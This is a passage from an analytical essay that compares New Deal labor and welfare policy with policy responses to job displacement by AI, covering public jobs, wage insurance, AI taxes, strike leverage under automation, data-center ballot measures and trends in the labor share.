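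The fear faded around 1923. The laws Norway had already put into effect survived, but politicians dropped proposals they had only discussed, including one to bring industry into public ownership. This is strong evidence for the commitment problem and also supports Rasmussen and Knutsen's view that a working program is hard to take back.

### Revolutions abroad and the right to vote

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, test the original claim about voting rights in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They can't observe fear directly either, so they use revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of a revolution abroad may encourage rebels at home and warn rulers of what could happen to them. In 1830, after a revolution in France, the British politician Lord Grey told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

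In 12 western European countries, an additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote. In a wider group of 21 countries, an additional revolution raised the odds of a voting reform by 75 percent. For example, a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in a normal year would instead have a chance of just over 8 percent.

A revolution abroad can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so some rulers may have been persuaded rather than frightened. Aidt and Jensen try to adjust for this and for other influences such as income, education and war. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. In their model, however, elites who can repress opposition easily, or who have a lot to lose from democracy, react to the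 same news by cracking down.

The commitment problem also implies that a government facing frequent unrest has less need to share power, because people can expect it to keep paying them off. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) examined this in Imperial Russia and found that peasants received less representation in new local governments where they had protested more often in the previous decade. That matches the prediction, but officials may just have refused to give power to the peasants they feared most.

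### Is fear the best explanation?

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi attributes welfare states to workers' power. Workers can't store up their labor the way employers accumulate capital, so they have to rely on numbers and organize unions and parties. In his view, reforms expand as these organizations grow, and elites resist until they lose. Rasmussen and Knutsen's estimate hardly changes when they account for whether a country had a social democratic party. It even rises when they account for union membership, although they have membership data for only 25 countries.

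Korpi's theory does not easily explain the timing of the Wagner Act, because unions were still small in 1934 and had no party of their own. It better explains the company pensions that much larger unions won in the late 1940s.

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that large falls in inequality have come mainly from mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. American incomes followed this pattern closely, since most of the leveling came during the Second World War. War explains the reforms of 1935 much less well, because Congress passed the main New Deal laws in peacetime. Norway also shortened its working day after staying neutral in the First World War, and Rasmussen and Knutsen's estimate for working hours falls only from 10.8 to 10 when they account for the share of people in the armed forces.

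In other theories, elites concede without a threat. Acemoglu mentions one in which they extend the vote because they benefit from better-educated workers, and another in which a wider vote reduces costly political favors. Gerard Swope, who supported social insurance, and the companies that wanted relief from their own pension costs genuinely wanted reform, but they were a minority of American employers.

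Elites may also miscalculate. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) questions whether rulers usually share power on purpose, since they should often have been able to avoid losing it. A similar miscalculation probably helped the Wagner Act, because employers who relied on the Supreme Court to strike it down lost time they could have used to bargain for a milder version.

### Why repression in 1919 and reform in 1935?

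According to Rasmussen and Knutsen, the United States and Japan met the Bolshevik threat with repression instead of new social policies. They suggest two possible reasons: national programs are hard to create in a federal country, and repression is less risky for elites where workers have no strong organizations with which to retaliate.

The federal system explains better than weak unions why the American government acted differently in 1935. The system was still in place, but social policy had moved to Washington, which made a national program much easier to pass. Unions were smaller in 1935 than in 1920, so their weakness can't explain the change.

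Control over the police and the army also matters. In the model, a single elite owns the wealth and commands the troops. At Flint, General Motors owned the plants, but Governor Murphy commanded the National Guard. He needed workers' votes, so the company couldn't get the repression it wanted. In the Arkansas cotton counties, planters and sheriffs were on the same side, so planters faced no such obstacle when they moved against the tenants' union.

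## What did the New Deal do about jobs lost to machines, and which of its tools suit today?

Many Americans in the 1930s blamed machines for unemployment. Most economists now blame a collapse in spending, and the New Deal's job programs mostly dealt with that. Some of the New Deal's tools would also help people who permanently lost their work to AI, but it had very little to offer an economy in which owners of capital receive most of the income.

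### The 1930s argument about machines

In late 1932, engineers working at Columbia University under Howard Scott became briefly famous for a theory they called Technocracy. They argued that industry could now produce plenty with few workers, and that people without wages couldn't buy what it made. They wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. Reporters soon found that Scott had exaggerated his credentials, and Columbia cut its ties with him in January 1933.

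People still worried about losing jobs to machines after the craze ended. In 1935 the WPA set up a National Research Project on reemployment and changes in industrial technique, which produced dozens of studies of particular industries. Its director, David Weintraub, calculated in 1937 that output would have to be 20 percent higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back down to its 1929 level. For example, if 100 workers made 100 units in 1929 and each worker later made 10 percent more, employing a workforce that had grown to 109 would mean producing about 120 units.

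Congress took up the subject through the Temporary National Economic Committee, which it created in 1938 to investigate concentrated economic power. In January 1940, Roosevelt told Congress that the country faced the task of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away". At the committee's hearings on technology that April, Philip Murray of the steelworkers' union said that new automatic rolling mills were putting some 85,000 men out of work. Manufacturers answered that machines lowered prices and created new industries. The committee's chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, proposed a tax that would favor companies that used more labor, but it didn't pass.

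### What caused the unemployment

Timing is the best evidence that machines were not the main cause of unemployment during the Depression. Unemployment rose from about 3 percent in 1929 to about 25 percent in 1933 because spending fell, and companies were buying very little new equipment at the time. Military orders brought it down to 1.2 percent in 1944, when factories had more and better machines than ever.

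Weintraub's argument still had some merit. The economic historian Alexander Field calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. He estimates that the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929, with hardly any increase in private hours worked. Because each hour of work produced more, returning to the old level of output wasn't enough to restore employment. By 1937 output had passed its 1929 level, but 14 percent of workers still had no regular job.

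Some people lost their work to machines permanently. Telephone companies were replacing operators with mechanical switches in these years, and James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years later the operators tended to be in lower-paid work or no longer working. But most of the unemployed in 1933 had lost their jobs because their employers had no customers. An employer that replaces workers with AI may have plenty of customers and no reason to hire those workers back.

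### How many jobs could AI take?

Because nobody knows how AI will affect the economy, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the next 30 years without assigning probabilities to them. Productivity here means output from a given amount of labor and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers displaced | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with forecast |
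|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 49% of GDP lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, Chinese imports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. In the fourth scenario, AI displaces about 10 million people, a far smaller share of workers than were unemployed in 1933.

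How much AI reduces the debt depends partly on how the government taxes the gains. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth in the fourth scenario as in the second, but the debt falls by the same amount in both because the government taxes capital more lightly than work. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 percent on the new capital income. If the extra income went to both capital and labor and the government collected 25.9 percent of it, the average rate for the richest fifth, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

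### Shorter hours

Hugo Black, a senator from Alabama, wanted to divide the remaining work among more people. His bill would have banned from interstate trade any goods made in a factory or mine where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. Black expected it to create six million jobs, and the American Federation of Labor supported it. The Senate passed it in April 1933 by 53 votes to 30.

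The problem was that the bill didn't mention pay. Take three workers who each earned 40 cents an hour for 40 hours, or $16 a week. Under a 30-hour limit, their employer could hire a fourth person and pay each of them $12. The total would still be $48, so the four workers together could buy no more than the three had before. If the employer instead kept weekly pay at $16, labor would cost about 53 cents an hour, a third more, and a company with few orders would have reason to hire fewer people.

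Manufacturers opposed the bill. Roosevelt thought a fixed limit was too rigid for work such as dairying. His advisers doubted that the bill was constitutional, because in 1918 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban on goods made with child labor. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, suggested adding minimum wages and letting boards approve longer hours, which employers liked even less. The administration then dropped the bill in favor of the recovery act, whose industry codes mostly limited work to 40 hours a week.

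It did try a milder version that summer, asking employers to agree to a 35-hour week in factories and higher hourly pay. The economist Jason Taylor estimates that the shorter week created more than a million jobs within months, but that the required raises undid part of the gain. The average factory week fell from 44 hours in 1929 to 38 in 1933 and to under 35 in 1934. Much of the fall from 1929 to 1933 occurred because factories had too little work.

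The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 allowed long hours but required employers to pay one and a half times the usual rate beyond 44 hours a week. By October 1940 the threshold was 40 hours. For a worker on 40 cents an hour, the forty-first hour then cost the employer 60 cents, so it was often cheaper to hire somebody else. The rule cost the government almost nothing. Southern employers and their allies in Congress led the opposition to the act.

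The act changed little in manufacturing, where the average week was already below 40 hours. It had more effect in wholesale trade. The economic historian Dora Costa compared wholesale workers with retail workers, whom the act mostly left out, and found that the share of wholesale workers working more than 40 hours fell by roughly a fifth.

In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed lowering the overtime limit to 32 hours over four years without any loss of pay. His plan has the same weakness as the 30-hour week at full pay, unless productivity rises fast enough to cover the extra cost. AI might raise productivity that fast, but the displaced workers would also have to be able to do the work that others gave up. A hospital that cut its surgeons' hours couldn't fill the gaps with former call center workers. Dynan and colleagues therefore consider shorter weeks only for their fourth scenario, a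 permanent shortage of jobs.

### Public jobs

The WPA employed 3.3 million people at its peak, about 6 percent of the labor force. The Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) sent young men, mostly from families on relief, to camps where they planted trees and built parks. They earned $30 a month and usually had to send $25 of it home. Dynan and colleagues put each program at about 3 million people, but their CCC figure includes everyone who joined over nine years. The CCC had only about 500,000 members at its peak.

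Public jobs cost more than cash relief. The CCC spent about $1,000 a year on each man, nearly three times his pay, because it also housed, fed and supervised him. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, recounts that aides told Roosevelt sending checks could be much cheaper. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway because he wanted to protect people's "self-respect, their self-reliance and courage and determination". Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, also cites research showing that CCC members lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

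Business groups disliked the WPA's cost and its competition for workers, while building unions feared that its low pay would lower their members' wages. Critics said that people were settling into public jobs. In 1939 Congress ordered the WPA to dismiss most workers who had been on its rolls for 18 months. A survey of large cities that November found that only about one in eight of those dismissed had a private job. Most of them had evidently stayed with the WPA because they could not find other work.

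The clearest modern counterpart is a bill that Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced in August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) names the WPA as a model and credits it with helping to end the Depression, though the Depression ended mainly because of the war.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to tax AI companies and use the money to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Companies would pay a tax on either the value of tokens, the small units of text used to measure AI use, or revenue from AI services, whichever tax was higher. The rates would be 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue as long as unemployment was 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment after that.

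Casar wants to tax the use of AI instead of AI companies' profits because employers may lay people off long before those companies make any profit. He also points out that employers pay payroll tax on a worker but not on software that does the same job. He would keep adjusting the rate until AI no longer raised unemployment, much as the government adjusts a fee on phone companies every quarter to pay for cheap service for poor households. He would welcome it if the tax slowed the spread of AI.

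The starting tax rates would pay for few jobs. A 3 percent tax raises $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough for 50,000 public jobs if each costs $60,000 a year with supervision and materials. A program as large as the WPA relative to the labor force, now 170 million, would employ about 10 million people, roughly the number displaced in the fourth scenario. It would cost $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of national output. To fund it, the government would have to raise the tax rate enormously or find most of the money elsewhere.

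Because the tax is linked to unemployment, it could also rise in an ordinary recession, when AI is not to blame and companies are already cutting back. In a slump like that of the 1930s, borrowing the money is better than imposing a new tax, which takes back some of the spending that the jobs create.

The work would also have to be different. Dynan and colleagues doubt that traditional public works would employ many displaced people, because construction now needs much more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s. They prefer care for children and old people, which takes less capital and many families can't afford. This supports half of Casar's list better than the other half. Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with a larger AmeriCorps, the national service program. She thinks the biggest obstacle to any long-term program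 is health insurance, because most Americans who lose a job also lose their employer's contribution to it.

### Would people rather have the money?

Sperling argues that the goal should be full employment, and he criticizes plans to pay every American an equal "AI dividend". He thinks such plans undervalue the purpose and company people find in work, and that their huge cost would leave little money for creating jobs. He also argues that workers can bargain for a share of rising productivity when employers compete to hire them, and that a dividend does nothing to create that competition.

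Surveys partly support him. Dynan and colleagues report a poll that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost all paid work. The most popular way of providing an income was a guaranteed public job, chosen by 39 percent, but 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, yet most said they would leave it if guaranteed the same income. A fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120 percent of their salary to leave. People may overestimate how happily they would quit, and choosing to leave a job is different from being laid off. But the answers suggest that many people would accept a generous enough income in place of their present job.

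### Insurance against losing a job

Unemployment insurance came too late for most victims of the Depression. States collected the payroll tax first, and nearly all began paying benefits in 1938 or 1939. Workers also needed recent earnings from a covered job, which the long-term unemployed didn't have. A typical state paid about half a worker's former wage, up to $15 a week, for at most about four months. Employers, most of whom had opposed the program, could lower their tax rate by laying off fewer people.

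That design works well for someone waiting for a factory to reopen. It gives people money when spending is falling, and nobody has to decide why they lost their jobs. Benefits still replace about half of a worker's wage up to a cap, usually for 26 weeks. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, many eligible people never apply because they are confused by the rules or find the application too complicated.

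In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to double the limit on unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Longer benefits give people time to learn a new trade, but they also weaken the incentive to search for work, which matters less when there are few jobs to find.

Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays much less than their old one, a loss that even a year of unemployment benefits doesn't cover. Under the Trade Adjustment Assistance program, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports, people aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. The program also paid for training and for longer unemployment benefits while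 workers trained.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that access to this wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. In separate research, Hyman found that the program's training and other help raised earnings over the next ten years, though the effect had faded by the end. These results count against Solon and Gramm's view in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier programs did little for the people they were meant to help.

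Solon and Gramm have a better case if they mean the whole displaced workforce. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was designed for. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI was the cause would be even harder, since a company may reorganize, lose customers and buy new software in the same year. The program stopped taking workers who lost their jobs after June 2022. Dynan and colleagues suggest opening any successor to everyone who loses a job because of a large structural change, using evidence such as mass layoffs or shrinking employment in an occupation.

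Several groups want to revive some version of it. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would offer wage insurance to workers over a certain age and pay for it with higher taxes on investment income. The economist Robert Litan proposed a general wage insurance program with Lori Kletzer in 2001. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan 2026) sets out the costs of protecting workers from disruption by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for waiting.

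*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining. In 1935 Congress passed separate laws on unions and unemployment insurance, and workers did not have to join a union to collect benefits. Running these programs would bring unions into contact with people across the country, which is one of the plan's aims. Employers would probably resist the plan for that reason, much more than they would resist longer-lasting benefits.

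### Pensions that empty jobs

One motive for creating Social Security, according to the agency's historian, Larry DeWitt, was to coax older workers into retiring so that younger ones could take their jobs. The original law withheld a person's pension for any month in which he had a regular job.

Old-age insurance had little effect in the 1930s, because monthly pensions only started in 1940. Old-age assistance, the separate program for old people in need, had about two million recipients by then. The economists Daniel Fetter and Lee Lockwood estimate that it lowered the share of men aged 65 to 74 who were in the labor force by 8.5 percentage points, more than half of the decline in that decade. Pensions can therefore lead people to stop working, but the estimate doesn't measure how many younger people got jobs as a result, and a struggling employer might not replace a worker who retired.

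Dynan and colleagues suggest that in their fourth scenario Congress could lower the ages for full Social Security benefits (now 67) and for Medicare, the health insurance program for older people (now 65). This would be expensive and would reverse decades of efforts to keep people working longer. It would help displaced workers near retirement more reliably than younger ones. A German study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they retired, perhaps because nobody expected them to work any longer.

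### Owning part of the companies

The New Deal had no plan to share income from capital directly. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, bought more than $1 billion of shares in about 6,000 banks, but it did so to rescue the banks and later sold the shares back.

Sanders now wants the government to take a lasting stake in AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies, Osmonbekov reports. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give each of 340 million people about $118 a year. By comparison, a basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

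The case for public ownership is strongest if AI can eventually do everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking by humans or AI. As long as AI is only a tool, people remain necessary and their wages grow with the economy. If AI can do all the essential thinking, it can replace human work without limit. Computers and robots become the scarce part of production, and their owners' share of income approaches 100 percent. Taxing wages to help the unemployed would then raise almost nothing, and only policies that share the income from capital could reduce inequality for long.

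This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI can do every essential task. Dynan and colleagues cite other economists who think the share going to capital might settle well below 100 percent even with nearly complete automation. They also warn that a public fund might start as a passive investor and become a political one, and that it could suffer embarrassing losses if it bought into young private companies. But they think a later Congress would find it harder to undo ownership than a tax rate, which is a real advantage if capital owners are gaining political power.

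### Matching the tool to the problem

A single program can suit one cause of unemployment and be nearly useless against another.

| Tool | Customers stop spending | Old jobs disappear and new ones emerge | Permanently too few jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-hour week with lower weekly pay | Spreads jobs but adds no spending | Poor fit | Spreads jobs if displaced people can do them |
| Public jobs | Good fit, especially with borrowed money | Useful for a while | Good fit if the work is useful and lasting |
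| Unemployment insurance | Good fit | Helps at first, but ends too soon | Poor fit |
| Wage insurance and training | Poor fit, as few employers are hiring | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Earlier pensions | Some help | Some help for older workers | Some help, at high cost |
| Public fund or dividend | Too slow to start | Shares income but restores no careers | Good fit for income, but provides no work |

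The 30-hour bill, as Black wrote it, is poorly suited to the first two problems. It would have left total wages unchanged in a slump caused by too little spending, and it would have done nothing for a telephone operator whose skill employers no longer needed. Public jobs are the most flexible tool, though workers like the operator who stayed in them for long could be delayed in moving to better work.

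Since nobody knows which of these problems AI will cause, Dynan and colleagues suggest starting several small programs, or passing laws in advance that take effect automatically if conditions worsen. They point out that much of the debate about Chinese imports came after the damage was entrenched. With an automatic trigger, reformers would also not need to win a new fight in Congress during a crisis, which reformers in the 1930s managed only with large majorities.

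The choice of trigger matters a lot because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In the fourth scenario, the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points, while the share of people in the labor force falls by 4. From 4.1 percent in November 2026, unemployment would reach only about 6 percent, just above the level at which Casar's tax rates start to rise, even though about 10 million people had been displaced. Dynan and colleagues mention capital's share of income as another possible trigger, at least for buying shares for a public fund. For a jobs program, the share of working-age adults with a job would be a better trigger than the unemployment rate.

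## Would the same pressures work if machines did the work?

A jobs program with a well-chosen trigger still has to pass Congress. Reformers in the 1930s got their laws through with the help of strikes, elections and a slump in which business had already stopped investing. Automation would weaken strikes the most, because a strike works by withholding labor. People who lose their jobs can still vote, so electoral pressure should weaken less, at least for a while. Business would also have much more investment to withhold than it did in 1933.

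### What a strike costs when machines keep running

Suppose a strike costs a company *S* dollars per day when people do all the work. If machines can keep doing a share *a* of that work, the company loses only *S*(1 − *a*) per day. The most it should pay to avoid the strike is that daily loss times the number of days it expects the strike to last. Here is a made-up company with 10,000 workers that would lose $10 million per day and expects a 20-day strike.

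| Share of work that machines can do | Loss per day | Most the company would pay | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $200 million | $20,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $100 million | $10,000 |
| 90% | $1 million | $20 million | $2,000 |

The strikers lose their full wages in every case, so they become more likely to give in first.

The last column assumes that the company keeps all its workers. If it automates 90 percent of the work and cuts its workforce to 1,000, the $20 million again comes to $20,000 for each remaining worker. A small group can still win good contracts in a highly automated industry, but the other 9,000 people can't strike because they no longer have jobs.

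The formula also assumes that the machines can run without the strikers, and often they can't. If cranes unload ships automatically but only people can unfasten the containers, a strike by those few people stops the port and costs the company the full S. General Motors was vulnerable in 1937 partly because its other factories needed parts from Flint. Expensive machinery also costs more to leave idle, which raises S. But a company that has lost a strike this way has a good reason to automate the jobs the strikers did.

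### Dockworkers, screenwriters and telephone operators

In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. President Joe Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act to halt the strike, and his officials pressed the employers to offer more. The employers raised their offer to a 62 percent pay increase over six years. In the 2025 contract, they agreed to keep a ban on fully automated terminals and to guarantee jobs alongside new semi-automated equipment. The dockworkers were in a strong position because their earlier contracts had limited automation and importers had few other ways to bring in goods.

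The West Coast dockworkers' union, which grew out of the 1934 strike, made a different bargain in 1960. It let employers bring in machines in return for a fund that paid for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. Existing members benefited, but the ports needed far fewer workers afterwards.

The Writers Guild of America struck the film and television studios for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract it won, AI output didn't count as a writer's work, so a studio couldn't cut a writer's pay or credit by giving them an AI draft. Studios also couldn't force writers to use AI. But the contract didn't ban studios from using AI themselves, and it left open whether they could train AI on old scripts. It also ran only until May 2026, and the software had improved a lot by then.

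The dockworkers and the writers struck before machines could do much of their work. The 1947 telephone strike shows what can happen once machines can. When about 350,000 telephone workers walked out that April, dial telephones kept most local calls going without operators. The strikers settled for well under half the raise they had demanded.

Few of the workers most exposed to AI could organize a strike. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), by the political scientist Andrew Hall, cites an index from the AI company Anthropic that ranks computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry clerks as the most exposed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, but only 5.9 percent in the private sector. The rate was 13.6 percent in transportation and warehousing, 1.3 percent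 in professional and technical services, and 0.8 percent in finance.

Low union membership can rise quickly. Unions more than doubled in size between 1933 and 1937, but employers were hiring again during much of that time. Programmers whose employer is replacing them with software would be organizing under much worse conditions.

### Votes that don't depend on a job

Townsend's followers were mostly too old to strike, yet Congress brought their first pensions forward by two years. No company would have lost sales if the WPA's workers had stopped work, but those workers could vote. People who lose their jobs to AI would have the same kind of influence, and there could be many more of them.

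Displaced office workers' influence would depend partly on where they live. Hall notes that five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's model Claude, though they have only 38 percent of the working-age population. They elect ten of the 100 senators. If job losses follow the same pattern, displaced office workers would be poorly represented in the Senate, unlike farmers in the 1930s. But Hall also cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves, so one layoff could change the votes of several friends and relatives who still have jobs.

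So far, Americans have used their votes against the AI industry most clearly in fights over data centers. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
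| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval for a data center | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

The one-sided result is less representative than it looks. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, nine had no legal force, and such questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Jobs also don't seem to have been the main issue. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concern about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility bills and pollution.

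Still, these voters have found a form of pressure that automation doesn't weaken. An AI company needs land, electricity and water however few people it employs, and local voters can sometimes deny it these. In Perry, Ohio, voters required developers of the largest data centers to give the community financial guarantees before they could get certain tax incentives. But a company can usually build elsewhere, much as milk from other states got around the farmers' blockade of Sioux City. Voters would have to pass such measures in many places, or win over state governments, to affect the whole industry.

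National polls from the spring of 2026 suggested that few people considered AI the country's most important issue. Fox News asked Americans in April to name that issue in their own words, and Hall calculates that at most 1 percent named AI. In another survey in January, AI was the fastest-rising issue but still ranked outside the top 20.

In Jacobs's November survey of four countries, workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The connection was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status more than for the pay. The survey can't show whether the fear of AI or the pessimism came first. Jacobs also discusses earlier research linking automation to support for right-wing populist parties, many of which don't want more generous benefits. Angry voters may therefore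 have plenty of influence but not use it to demand anything like the New Deal.

### An investment boom instead of a collapse

Business had little investment left to withhold in 1933, but AI companies are now spending heavily. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that "massive investment" in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, while total employment fell by 6,000. A government considering an AI tax must ask whether those factories would stop hiring, even if no company has threatened anything.

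Officials also worry about losing the industry to other countries. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* (Angelo, 2026) that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. In the 1930s, a federal law could keep companies from playing one state off against another. Congress can't make China adopt the same rules, so the structural power of AI companies is harder to remove this way. An agreement between the two governments could do it, but would be much harder to get than an act of Congress.

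This power would shrink if the boom ended. It is also weaker over data centers already running, because canceling a planned building costs a company much less than moving a finished one.

### Is AI already costing jobs?

The national unemployment rate shows little sign that AI is displacing workers. The rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. It fell because 178,000 people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million over the past year. Some of them may have given up looking because of AI, but retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the labor force. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

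Employers' explanations also suggest a small effect so far. Angelo reports 1.2 million layoffs in 2025, of which more than 50,000, or about 4 percent, were directly connected to AI. This is a rough guide, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or avoid mentioning it. Layoff counts also leave out young people who were never hired. Recent graduates now have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but Hall points out that they lost their advantage in late 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

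Most economists don't expect a jobs collapse soon. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, they predicted unemployment of around 5 percent, and 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. They were much less certain how many people would still be in the labor force in 2050. Under rapid progress, their forecasts ranged from roughly 45 to 65 percent of adults.

The labor share has changed much more than unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it was 63.9 percent at the start of 2000. Corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures employees'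 pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. That share is on track to be below half this year for the first time since 1929.

AI probably isn't the main reason for the labor share's long decline. Scheid (2026) attributes part of the recent fall to it, but the share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and had dropped well below that before most companies used AI. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of a few large firms.

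Pay can rise while the labor share falls, because the average hourly wage equals output per hour times the labor share. If automation raises output per hour from $80 to $100 while the labor share drops from 60 to 54 percent, the wage rises from $48 to $54. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because large companies used their market power to keep more of the income, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

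Recent figures on pay are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0 percent faster than prices over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Rainey reports that hourly wages, excluding benefits, rose 3 percent in the year to November, while prices rose about 3.7 percent. Workers are getting a smaller share of the economy, but on average they aren't suffering anything like the losses of the early 1930s.

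### Would voters turn against a boom?

If AI destroys jobs while the economy grows, Hall expects the politics to differ from those of the Depression. He thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had "taken a beating" along with farmers and the unemployed. Under what he calls jobless prosperity, owners and investors would get richer as other people lost their jobs. Voters would be angry about being shut out of the gains, and the winners would have more money to defend themselves. His closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when a stable political response took most of a century of protest, new parties and near-revolutions.

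He distinguishes public anxiety from a backlash, which he defines as concrete demands for punitive policies. He guesses that a backlash would require unemployment to rise by at least two percentage points and the public to blame AI for it. He admits the number is arbitrary, but he bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point swing would have made Donald Trump lose in 2024. But those estimates come mostly from periods when output and employment fell together, so they may not apply if unemployment rises during a boom.

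The history of the 1930s supports only part of Hall's argument. Losing money didn't make most business leaders willing to share. Prosperity doesn't rule out concessions either, since General Motors agreed to its generous 1950 contract in very good times. The company could afford to share, but it also faced a union that could shut down its plants. Owners who gain from AI may have the money to share without facing that pressure.

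The two-point threshold would also miss displaced people who stop looking for work, as would the trigger in Casar's bill. And a backlash at the polls doesn't guarantee reform. Unemployment rose by much more than two points in the first year of the Depression, but the 1930 elections didn't produce a New Deal. After the recession of 2008, voters elected Democrats and then, in 2010, gave the House to Republicans who wanted to cut spending.

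Some politicians have moved faster than Hall expected. In May 2026, he wrote that no bill yet combined a response to mass displacement with populist measures. Casar introduced his tax on AI in August, when unemployment was close to 4 percent. His bill and the data-center votes suggest that a national backlash could begin before unemployment rises much, though neither amounts to one.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

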